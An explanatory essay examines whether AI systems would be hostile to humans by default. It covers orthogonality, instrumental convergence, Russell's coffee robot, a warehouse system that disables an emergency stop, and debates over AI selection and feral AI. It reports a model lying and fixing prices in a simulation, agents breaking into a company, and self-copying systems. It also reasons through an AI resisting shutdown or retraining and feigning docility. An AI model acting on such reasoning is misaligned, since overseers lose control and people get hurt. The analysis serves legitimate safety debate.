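# Would AI systems be hostile to humans by default?

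## What it would mean for an AI to be hostile by default

The question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems would be hostile to humans by default is about the dispositions that advanced systems would start out with. Fiction has mostly portrayed such systems as hostile. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, manufactured workers revolt against their makers, and HAL 9000 and the Terminator later made the murderous machine a stock character. Researchers who worry about AI tend instead to describe a system that harms people while pursuing an unrelated goal. Sceptics doubt that machines would have any tendency to harm people.

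Goal-directed software is not inherently hostile. A program that plans delivery routes, for example, has no attitude toward people. But a system can seriously harm people without being hostile to them. Much of the disagreement about whether AI would be hostile by default comes from writers using "hostile", "open-ended" and "default" in different senses.

### Four kinds of bias against humans

Suppose a company tells an AI system to run a warehouse. Robots carry the goods, people work alongside them, and anyone on the floor can press an emergency button that stops every robot. One night the system disables the button, and the next morning a robot breaks a worker's arm. Any of four dispositions could have led the system to do this, and the incident report would be the same for each.

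| Disposition | Why the system disables the stop | What would make it leave the stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to humans as a final goal | Injuries are what it aims at | Nothing, short of a different goal |
| Indifference | It wants the stop's power supply for the battery chargers | Spare power from somewhere else |
| Instrumental conflict | Workers press the stop, and each press delays orders | Stops that cost no orders |
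| A learned tendency to disfavour humans | It treats alarms from people as less reliable than alarms from machines | The same alarms, coming from a sensor |

Hostility means a disposition to harm or disfavour humans as such, and not as a side effect of some other aim. This definition covers both a final goal of harming people and a learned tendency to disfavour them, though the two differ enormously in degree. A system with the goal would look for opportunities to cause harm, while one with the tendency might have no goal concerning people and would only give too little weight to what they say or to their interests when these came up.

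Indifference means giving human welfare no weight, for or against. It differs from ignorance, since an indifferent warehouse system may foresee that it will break someone's arm and go ahead anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this distinction in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the idea of an AI that takes revenge for unpaid work, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that makes humans vengeful. They also reject the idea of a machine that carries on with its task and never realises that people wanted something different. In their view, a system good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, and they worry that it would not care.

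In an instrumental conflict, the system's plan concerns people because they are the obstacle. The system need not be indifferent to them. Even if it gave some weight to avoiding injuries, it could still disable the stop if it gave more weight to the orders.

Real cases can be just as ambiguous. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, was told to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Such conduct hurts customers and suppliers, but the instruction to maximise profit is enough to explain it, so the episode is not evidence that the model dislikes people.

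### Goals, utility and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps with something else the agent values. If the warehouse system's final goal is to dispatch orders, keeping batteries charged is an instrumental goal.

The standard model of an agent that chooses well among means is the expected-utility maximiser. A utility function u gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. For each action a, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome o by the probability that a would lead to it, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total:

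EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Suppose the warehouse system's utility is the number of orders dispatched, plus an amount h for each injury. A positive h means hostility, zero means indifference, and a negative h means that the system counts injuries as bad. Suppose also that it expects 950 orders and no injuries with the stop in place, and 1,000 orders and a one-in-ten chance of an injury without it. It will then disable the stop whenever 1,000 + 0.1h is more than 950, which is true whenever h is above −500. A hostile system with h = 200, an indifferent system with h = 0, and a system that counts an injury as a loss of 200 orders (h = −200) would therefore all disable it. If the stop didn't reduce the number of orders, only the hostile system would have a reason to disable it.

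A learned bias can instead affect the system's probability estimates. A system with h = −1,000 would keep the stop in this example. But if it discounted the workers' warnings and put the chance of an injury at one in fifty, the total for disabling the stop would be 980, and the system would disable it.

Nothing in the formula favours one value of h over another. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that expected-utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. It describes how an agent pursues its goals without specifying them. Actual models also fit this description only loosely. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities to pursue the goal they were given. Most could estimate the height of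 a block from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger one.

Much of the mathematics on this subject uses a more specific model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and rewards. In the usual version, the agent moves indefinitely through a finite set of states and tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the warehouse, a state would record the position of every robot, parcel and worker. The workers appear only as part of the state, and whether their injuries matter depends entirely on the reward function.

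*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If the thesis is right, a system's intelligence alone gives little reason to expect it to conclude that injuring people is wrong, or that people are a nuisance. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

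The natural objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Häggström (2018) examines this objection as one of four challenges in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if such facts motivated every fully rational being, since a system might be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physical systems.

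All of this concerns what is possible, and it implies neither friendliness nor hostility. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects humans might still be hard in practice, and he suspects that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would be technically easier.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn human values from the same writing as human knowledge and so tend to select answers that are both correct and ethically acceptable. That seems a fair description of how they usually answer, but it doesn't refute the thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. The thesis is little help in predicting which of those combinations a particular training method will produce.

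### What "open-ended" can mean

Arguments about dangerous AI often depend on "open-ended" goals, a phrase with several meanings. One is that the objective has no stopping point. "Dispatch as many orders as possible" is the obvious example, but an objective that looks finite can also lack a stopping point. *Task goal*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, illustrates this with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick maximises expected utility and no outcome is better than a full cauldron. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. Another bucket slightly raises the probability that it is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. In a similar example from Bostrom, an agent makes exactly 32 paperclips and then acquires more and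 more resources to check that it has done so, provided that no alternative has higher expected utility.

An open-ended objective is one with no point at which the system has done enough, or with no stated limits on means, time or scope. If the broomstick is told that a 95 per cent probability of a cauldron at least 90 per cent full is enough, it can finish, but nothing forbids it to flood the workshop on the way. "Run the warehouse" has no end date, and it is unclear whether the job extends to the suppliers or the road outside. Adding only a deadline would still leave no point at which the system has done enough. The broomstick in the entry has to finish before 1 p.m. and floods the workshop anyway. A companion entry, *task agi*, describes the opposite, a task that a system can complete inside a limited region of space and time, with a limited amount of effort.

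Some researchers use "open-ended" differently, for systems that keep producing new things, often including new tasks for themselves. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, however much the observer has learned so far, some later products will be harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the past products improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon knows all there is to know about the noise. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had a very closed objective, to win a game of Go, but it qualifies because during training it kept finding strategies that experts did not expect and could learn from.

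Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended agents pose a distinct safety problem because they have no fixed objective to check and may change after passing a test. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that was free to choose its own tasks. Over many unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, all common exercises in the training data, and its choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. These mundane choices are slight evidence against the idea that a system without orders would pursue grand projects of its own. However, the observations were informal and covered only one experimental system, which had little opportunity to do anything grand.

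### Where a language model's dispositions come from

Nobody types in a value for h when building the language models that power current AI agents, although the warehouse arithmetic treated the system as if somebody had. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue across a vast body of mostly human writing. To predict a story or a forum argument well, the model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who must understand the psychology of many characters, and the characters in the training text include some hostile robots.

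In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one of the many characters that pretraining made available. Developers can also deliberately shape that character's personality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this character training and distinguishes it from prompting the model to play, say, a burnt-out employee, because character training changes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and holds up better.

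Reinforcement learning on tasks also shapes the model. For instance, the model attempts a programming problem, an automatic check scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This could instil goal-directed habits that have little basis in any character in human text. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go this way without human examples. They expect that much more such training could make their character-based account less accurate, though they noticed no such decline during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training.

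A language model receives its instructions after training. In the arrangement that Tarsney describes, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and returns the results. The model interprets an instruction such as "Run the warehouse" using everything it has already learned. An engineer can read a conventional program's objective in its code, but whatever plays that part in a language model is spread over billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand, and people learn about it largely by watching what the system does. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the account by Marks and colleagues, describes assistants as "grown" rather than programmed, and suggests that training produces human-like behaviour unless someone prevents it. Human-like behaviour is not necessarily benevolent,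 and a model could learn both politeness and a bias against humans from the same text.

### What "by default" can mean

"By default" can mean what holds for a goal picked at random. Tarsney uses random goals to represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants. His probability distribution over utility functions rules none of them out in advance, and it is symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. If two outcomes differ only in whether a worker gets hurt, a random goal is therefore exactly as likely to rank the injury above its absence as below it, so random goals are not biased against people. However, many of them may be served by the same means, such as survival and resources, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence.

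"By default" can also mean what ordinary training produces. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds the evidence from actual models fairly reassuring. Language models show a high degree of moral understanding, and the paper argues that this makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. It adds that trained systems have carried wrong goals into new environments, but that no known case comes close to the severity of a catastrophe and many involve very simple systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the danger lies in AI not caring, moral understanding is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper also grants that misaligned goals (goals that differ from what designers or users want) may be hard to detect in a system with reasons to hide them.

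In the remaining sense, "by default" describes what would happen if nobody took precautions. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described basic drives in advanced systems, which Bostrom quotes him as defining as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A warehouse system could have such a tendency by default and still be safe when it starts work, if its developers had counteracted the tendency well. The good behavior of a heavily trained chatbot is therefore weak evidence against Omohundro's claim, and a result about random goals is weak evidence about how the chatbot will behave. Applying claims about default tendencies to trained systems requires another premise. Tarsney states it explicitly, writing that it is hard to be very confident, before a system goes into use, that training has removed a default tendency. He is unsure how hard this will be.

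## The view that machines have no source of hostility

Arguments against expecting hostile machines usually start from biology. Animals fight over food, mates and rank because doing so helped their ancestors survive, and computers have no such ancestors. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They were responding to the assumption, familiar from films, that any sufficiently intelligent system would do whatever it took to survive and probably end up ruling people.

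### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence is a means to goals that must come from somewhere else. In living things, those goals came from natural selection. Organisms that tended to survive and reproduce left more descendants, so even the simplest organisms now have instincts for both. Intelligence spread because it helped them survive and reproduce, as horns and claws did. Among our often violent primate ancestors, it also helped individuals rise in rank, and Zador and LeCun think this is why people confuse being intelligent with wanting power. AI systems never had to compete to survive, so nothing has given them a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

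The claim about intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people more often cite as a reason for alarm.

Zador and LeCun also compare humans with two other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Male elephants live in looser groups and frequently fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, but males occasionally fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

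Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, yet they treat rivals very differently, so intelligence can't explain the fighting. But all these animals evolved by natural selection, and a female elephant with no interest in rank will still flee from danger. The comparison shows that an intelligent animal can lack a drive to dominate, but it has no bearing on whether an intelligent system would lack a drive to survive. It also creates a problem for Zador and LeCun. They say male elephants fight because only the winners reproduce, and something similar might happen to AI systems if they compete to be the ones that people copy.

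The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a shorter version of the argument, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress. Pinker writes that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and that we already know of a highly advanced intelligence without this defect, namely women. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings a desire for conquest. Boudry admits in a footnote, however, that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone meddle with their goals in life. An AI system that likewise resisted shutdown or correction could be dangerous without any interest in conquest.

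According to Boudry, Pinker accepts that the situation would be different if people forced superintelligent systems to compete in an unsupervised Darwinian tournament. The argument therefore depends on how AI systems are created.

### Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve by natural selection after all. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which don't require genes or living things: individuals in a population must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others.

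AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. They differ in goals, knowledge and planning ability. Developers adapt earlier versions, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Successful systems gain users and imitators. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Chrome won users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built its newer browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology.

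Hendrycks thinks that this process will favour deception, self-preservation and power-seeking. He compares it to natural selection in lions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers readier to mate again. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long, because its carriers would leave fewer offspring. Hendrycks expects a similar effect in business. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has more options, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable, and other companies will adopt agents like it or fall behind. These traits could spread quickly, since many generations of AI systems might pass in minutes.

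By "selfishness" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly in this sense. So he is mostly predicting indifference to people, together with traits that help a system to persist. (The lions have nothing against cubs as such, either.)

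### Domestication

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperament, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems evolve, then switches to a narrower one, blind selection with no breeder, to conclude that they will become selfish. Hendrycks had mentioned the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, but set it aside as having little theoretical importance. The difference is crucial for predicting what the animals will be like, even though it matters little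 for defining natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. An animal population that escapes and breeds on its own becomes feral, as would AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision. AI development also differs from textbook natural selection in that companies borrow ideas from one another, redesign systems in large leaps, and have engineers with some idea beforehand of what a change will do.

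A small calculation shows how much depends on who or what does the selecting. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations. When copies inherit the trait exactly, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the value of the trait in each individual, w is the number of copies that the individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Take 100 copies of the warehouse system, of which 50 resist shutdown (z = 1) and 50 do not (z = 0). If customers replace every compliant system with three copies of it and every resistant system with one, the covariance is −0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the resistant share falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Now suppose that the systems have spread beyond anyone's control, and that engineers trying to delete them all remove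 90 per cent of the compliant ones but only half of the resistant ones. The covariance is then +0.1 and w̄ is 0.3, and the resistant share rises to 83 per cent.

Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for lethality and keep full control over which ones it copied, just as people have bred some dogs for aggression. Such a system might well be hostile to some humans, but that would be because somebody wanted it to be.

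### What people select for

Customers want AI systems to be useful, and usefulness often requires obedience. Boudry and Friederich therefore expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. In a popular summary of the paper, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry notes that when chatbots encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave his spouse, companies rush to remove the behaviour. He argues that fierce competition can make products safer, and cites the airline industry. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. He argues similarly that no government competing for military advantage would want a weapon that pursued its own ends and might turn on its makers.

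Boudry's example of air travel is a good reply to the idea that competition must produce dangerous machines. But passengers have a strong interest in whether their own plane is safe, and everyone hears about a disaster. A company, by contrast, might not notice or might not mind that its AI agent gets results by deceiving other people. Boudry's other example, nuclear power, became safer largely because a frightened public demanded strict regulation, so it gives little reason to think that competition alone would have been enough.

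Flattery is harder to classify. Boudry sees the obsequiousness of chatbots as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated them. Hendrycks sees it as a failure of selection, because people reward answers they believe to be right and so favour systems that tell them what they expect to hear. Both descriptions seem to fit the behaviour, but Hendrycks's better explains why it is worrying. Developers control which systems get copied and still end up with a trait they didn't want. A flattering assistant isn't hostile to its users, but other unwanted traits could spread in the same way if they looked good to the people choosing between systems.

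Hendrycks's best example is a company with two AI systems, one that is simple to deactivate and one so embedded in daily operations that removing it would cause serious disruption. The company is more likely to keep the second, and later systems may resemble it. People make every decision here but still end up with systems that are difficult to switch off. This is compatible with the domestication argument, since Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. However, the system in this example could persist without any desire to survive, just as old payroll software stays in use because replacing it is a nuisance.

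Selection for persistence can thus make AI systems harder to remove well before it gives them any desires. Hendrycks's argument for a drive for self-preservation requires many rounds of selection in which systems that actively protect themselves do better and developers fail to notice or respond. That could happen, but his account of market competition doesn't show that it is likely.

### The dispute over feral AI

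In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Parasites and arms races have evolved in one such ecosystem, Tierra, a computer simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. They argue that some methods of AI development are moving toward the ecosystem scenario. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a new version, and tests the result.

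Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which Quillette published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He observes that people set the coding tests that largely determine which versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine produce offspring. None of the agents reproduces in the wild. He considers the system a sophisticated kind of breeding.

Müller and his co-authors have a more serious objection to the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of corn stalks, which don't affect a farmer's ability to stay in control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and humans control other species largely because they have more of it. Boudry answers that people have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now far outstrip the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. This shows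 that greater capability need not bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its obedience is weak evidence about how an agent that can write and run code would behave.

Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, competitors and criminals all want different things from it. Boudry replies that medieval farmers didn't coordinate their breeding either, and that a variety of tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He traces the harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes, if a platform selects for addictive systems or a criminal selects for systems that are good at attacking people. That seems right about where the hostility comes from, although people would still be harmed.

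Boudry condensed his criticism into a commentary for the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this copying is not yet a product of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

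In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, Boudry points out that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. But dogs don't understand the purpose of a breeding programme. He and Friederich had already considered an AI agent with situational awareness, one that understands what it is and how people have trained it. If such an agent were already somewhat selfish, it might pretend to be docile so that people would keep it. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. Their objection works against Hendrycks's evolutionary story, but it doesn't rule out a system that acquired a selfish aim in some other way. They acknowledge this when they say that they haven't ruled out other catastrophic forms of deception.

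Boudry goes further and denies that current language models deceive anyone in the full sense. In biology, he says, deception benefits the survival or reproduction of the deceiver or its genes. He argues that a language model in use has no such stake, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody, and that what looks like deception is an imitation of human text. This fits poorly with his earlier essay, which argues that developers respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining models and selecting against it. If so, whether a model gets caught does affect what later models are like, because developers can only select against deception they detect.

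He also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have persistent drives tied to a sense of self, while the goals of AI systems are narrow and depend on context, and a model that receives no request will do nothing. One reader objected that AI agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and mentioned that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident makes it less reassuring that an idle model does nothing, since companies build agents to give them tasks, but it is not evidence of an evolved survival instinct.

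There is more agreement about what would happen if AI systems did go feral. Boudry thinks self-replicating agents will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing them. Attempts to delete them would favour the variants that were hardest to delete, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He still expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than human extinction. One of his readers adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so escaped AI systems might stay fairly docile for a while. It is less clear how anyone would recognise the change. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to regulators until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

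### How far the argument reaches

Zador, LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to dominate people. Even Hendrycks doesn't claim that it would, since he attributes the dangerous traits to competition. There is no strong reason to expect competition to produce a drive to dominate either, as long as people decide which systems to copy and can see what they are choosing.

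Zador and LeCun go beyond this when they write that even in the worst case the robots will remain under our command. That would follow only if an evolved drive were the sole reason for a machine to resist control. A model might pick up bad habits from the writing of people, who did evolve. A machine might also resist control because doing so helped with its task. The indifferent warehouse system, for example, disabled the emergency stop without having a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry and Friederich place resistance of this kind outside the scope of their paper.

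## The view that harm needs no hostility

Omohundro (2008) made an early case in *The Basic AI Drives* that machines could harm people without any inborn urge to fight or dominate. He argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. His example in the talk (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) was a chess-playing robot. He predicted that a powerful enough one would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, even though playing chess sounds like a very safe goal. It would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He meant this to apply to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or from theorem provers.

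A robot that ranks futures by the amount of chess in them will rank its own shutdown near the bottom, because it cannot play while it is off. More time, space, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, and it has no prior reason to care whether it hurts anyone in getting them. Better algorithms would improve every later game, so it also has a reason to rewrite its own code. If its makers gave it an aversion to doing that, it might build a second program to do the computations it could not do itself.

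*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The paper allows for exceptions. A system that had become very poor might agree to promote a marketer's products for payment if the likely alternative was shutdown.

Another exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, bears directly on hostility. A system in a conflict might gain by giving itself a new value, retribution against anyone who harms it, and revealing this to its opponent. Its threats would become credible because it would now carry them out even when doing so harmed it. A system that started out indifferent could therefore give itself a final goal of hurting its attackers. That goal would be directed at attackers rather than at humans as such, but the difference would be slight if only humans were able to attack.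 Omohundro considers the case odd, and the strategy works only if the opponent can verify the system's values.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complained that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the point about chess and shutdown, while very smart people still disputed it vehemently. The logic is simple, but it establishes only that a chess-playing robot has *a* reason to avoid shutdown. Most of the serious disagreement is about how much that reason would weigh against others.

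### The five goals on Bostrom's list

Bostrom stated the idea more generally in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals, of which he lists five, raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with many final goals | Where the reason is weak |
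|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can do more to achieve its goal | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy could do the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its present final goals) | Its future self will go on working for those goals | Others will only make deals with it if it changes them |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | It can rely on expert advice, or the improvement costs too much |
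| Technological perfection | Better methods get more out of the same materials | Development costs more than it is likely to bring in |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project | Resources are expensive to get, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom considers goal-content integrity, which means keeping final goals unchanged, more fundamental for software than self-preservation. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, so the loss of one copy matters little if something with the same goal carries on. Such a system might let people switch it off and still resist retraining.

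The case for unlimited resource acquisition is less obvious. People accumulate wealth partly to gain status and attract mates, but Bostrom argues that a machine without these motives could still have reason to keep acquiring resources. Whatever its goal, advanced technology could turn extra matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems and defences. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to protect it. Expansion would also take much less effort once a single self-replicating space probe could start the process.

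Bostrom's argument for unlimited resource acquisition assumes technology that does not exist. He acknowledges that agents without easy ways to get and use resources may often find the investment not worthwhile, and that other powerful agents complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. His argument is therefore about a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition, and it has much less bearing on a coding agent that its user can stop.

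Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. He notes that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. An AI could likewise resist shutdown to protect its other aims, without any evolved instinct to do so.

Yudkowsky wrote the best-known statement of this view, also in 2008. He said that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are made of atoms it can use for something else. He later told the economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes him in a 2016 reply, that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, because it could turn the person into paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

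Yudkowsky had also warned against predicting what an AI will do from what it could do, a mistake he called the *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, because the AI may have no motive to bake them. Likewise, a system's ability to kill everyone is no evidence that it would try unless it also has a motive. Instrumental convergence could supply one that does not involve hatred.

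Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare AI systems to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligence to seek survival, better technology and more resources whatever its final goals are.

### Russell's coffee robot

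Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a case simple enough to calculate. His remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead sums up an argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* explains in its summary of the book that the robot's surest way to stay switched on is to disable its off switch.

The same year, Russell restated this as a Markov decision process in an online argument with LeCun and Zador about their *Scientific American* article. The transcript is *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot's only reward is for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the reward for coffee is 1, the probability of shutdown is 0.01, and pressing the button costs nothing. The expected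 rewards are then:

Press the button: 1 × 1 = 1

Leave it alone: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The optimal policy is to press, because the gain, though only 0.01, would remain positive for any chance of shutdown above zero. Russell stressed that nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. The human matters to the calculation only as a possible interruption, so the robot would treat a loose plug the same way.

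Very little concern for the human would be enough to change the result in this example. Let h be the value that the robot places on disabling the human, as in the warehouse example. The robot presses if 1 + h is more than 0.99, which means if h is above −0.01. An indifferent robot would press, and so would one that minded slightly, but a robot that valued the human's safety at more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee would not. Whether designers can reliably build in such concern for every situation is a separate dispute.

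Russell called his conclusion a simple mathematical observation, which is true for this MDP, but applying it to a real machine requires further assumptions. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, limits the claim to agents aware enough of their situation to connect their own shutdown with the missing coffee, and to cases where nobody has taken measures against the problem. A simple coffee machine isn't aware that people can unplug it. A real robot would also need some way of disabling people, which the toy example assumes it has.

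### Retaliation and the balance of power

Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the optimal solution. Attacking people is risky unless the robot is omnipotent, because they may retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots" whose only purpose is to stop other robots from killing humans.

Let r be the probability that retaliation stops the robot before it delivers the coffee. Pressing the button then gives the robot a 1 − r chance of delivering the coffee, while leaving it alone still gives a 0.99 chance. The robot therefore doesn't press it if r is above 0.01. If r is 0.05, for example, pressing gives only a 0.95 chance. The retaliation has to come before delivery, because a robot that cares only about one cup of coffee has no reason to fear punishment after serving it.

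Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. He compared Russell's solution to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. The answer is correct but neither natural nor likely. In his view, people think of killing first because humans so often resort to it.

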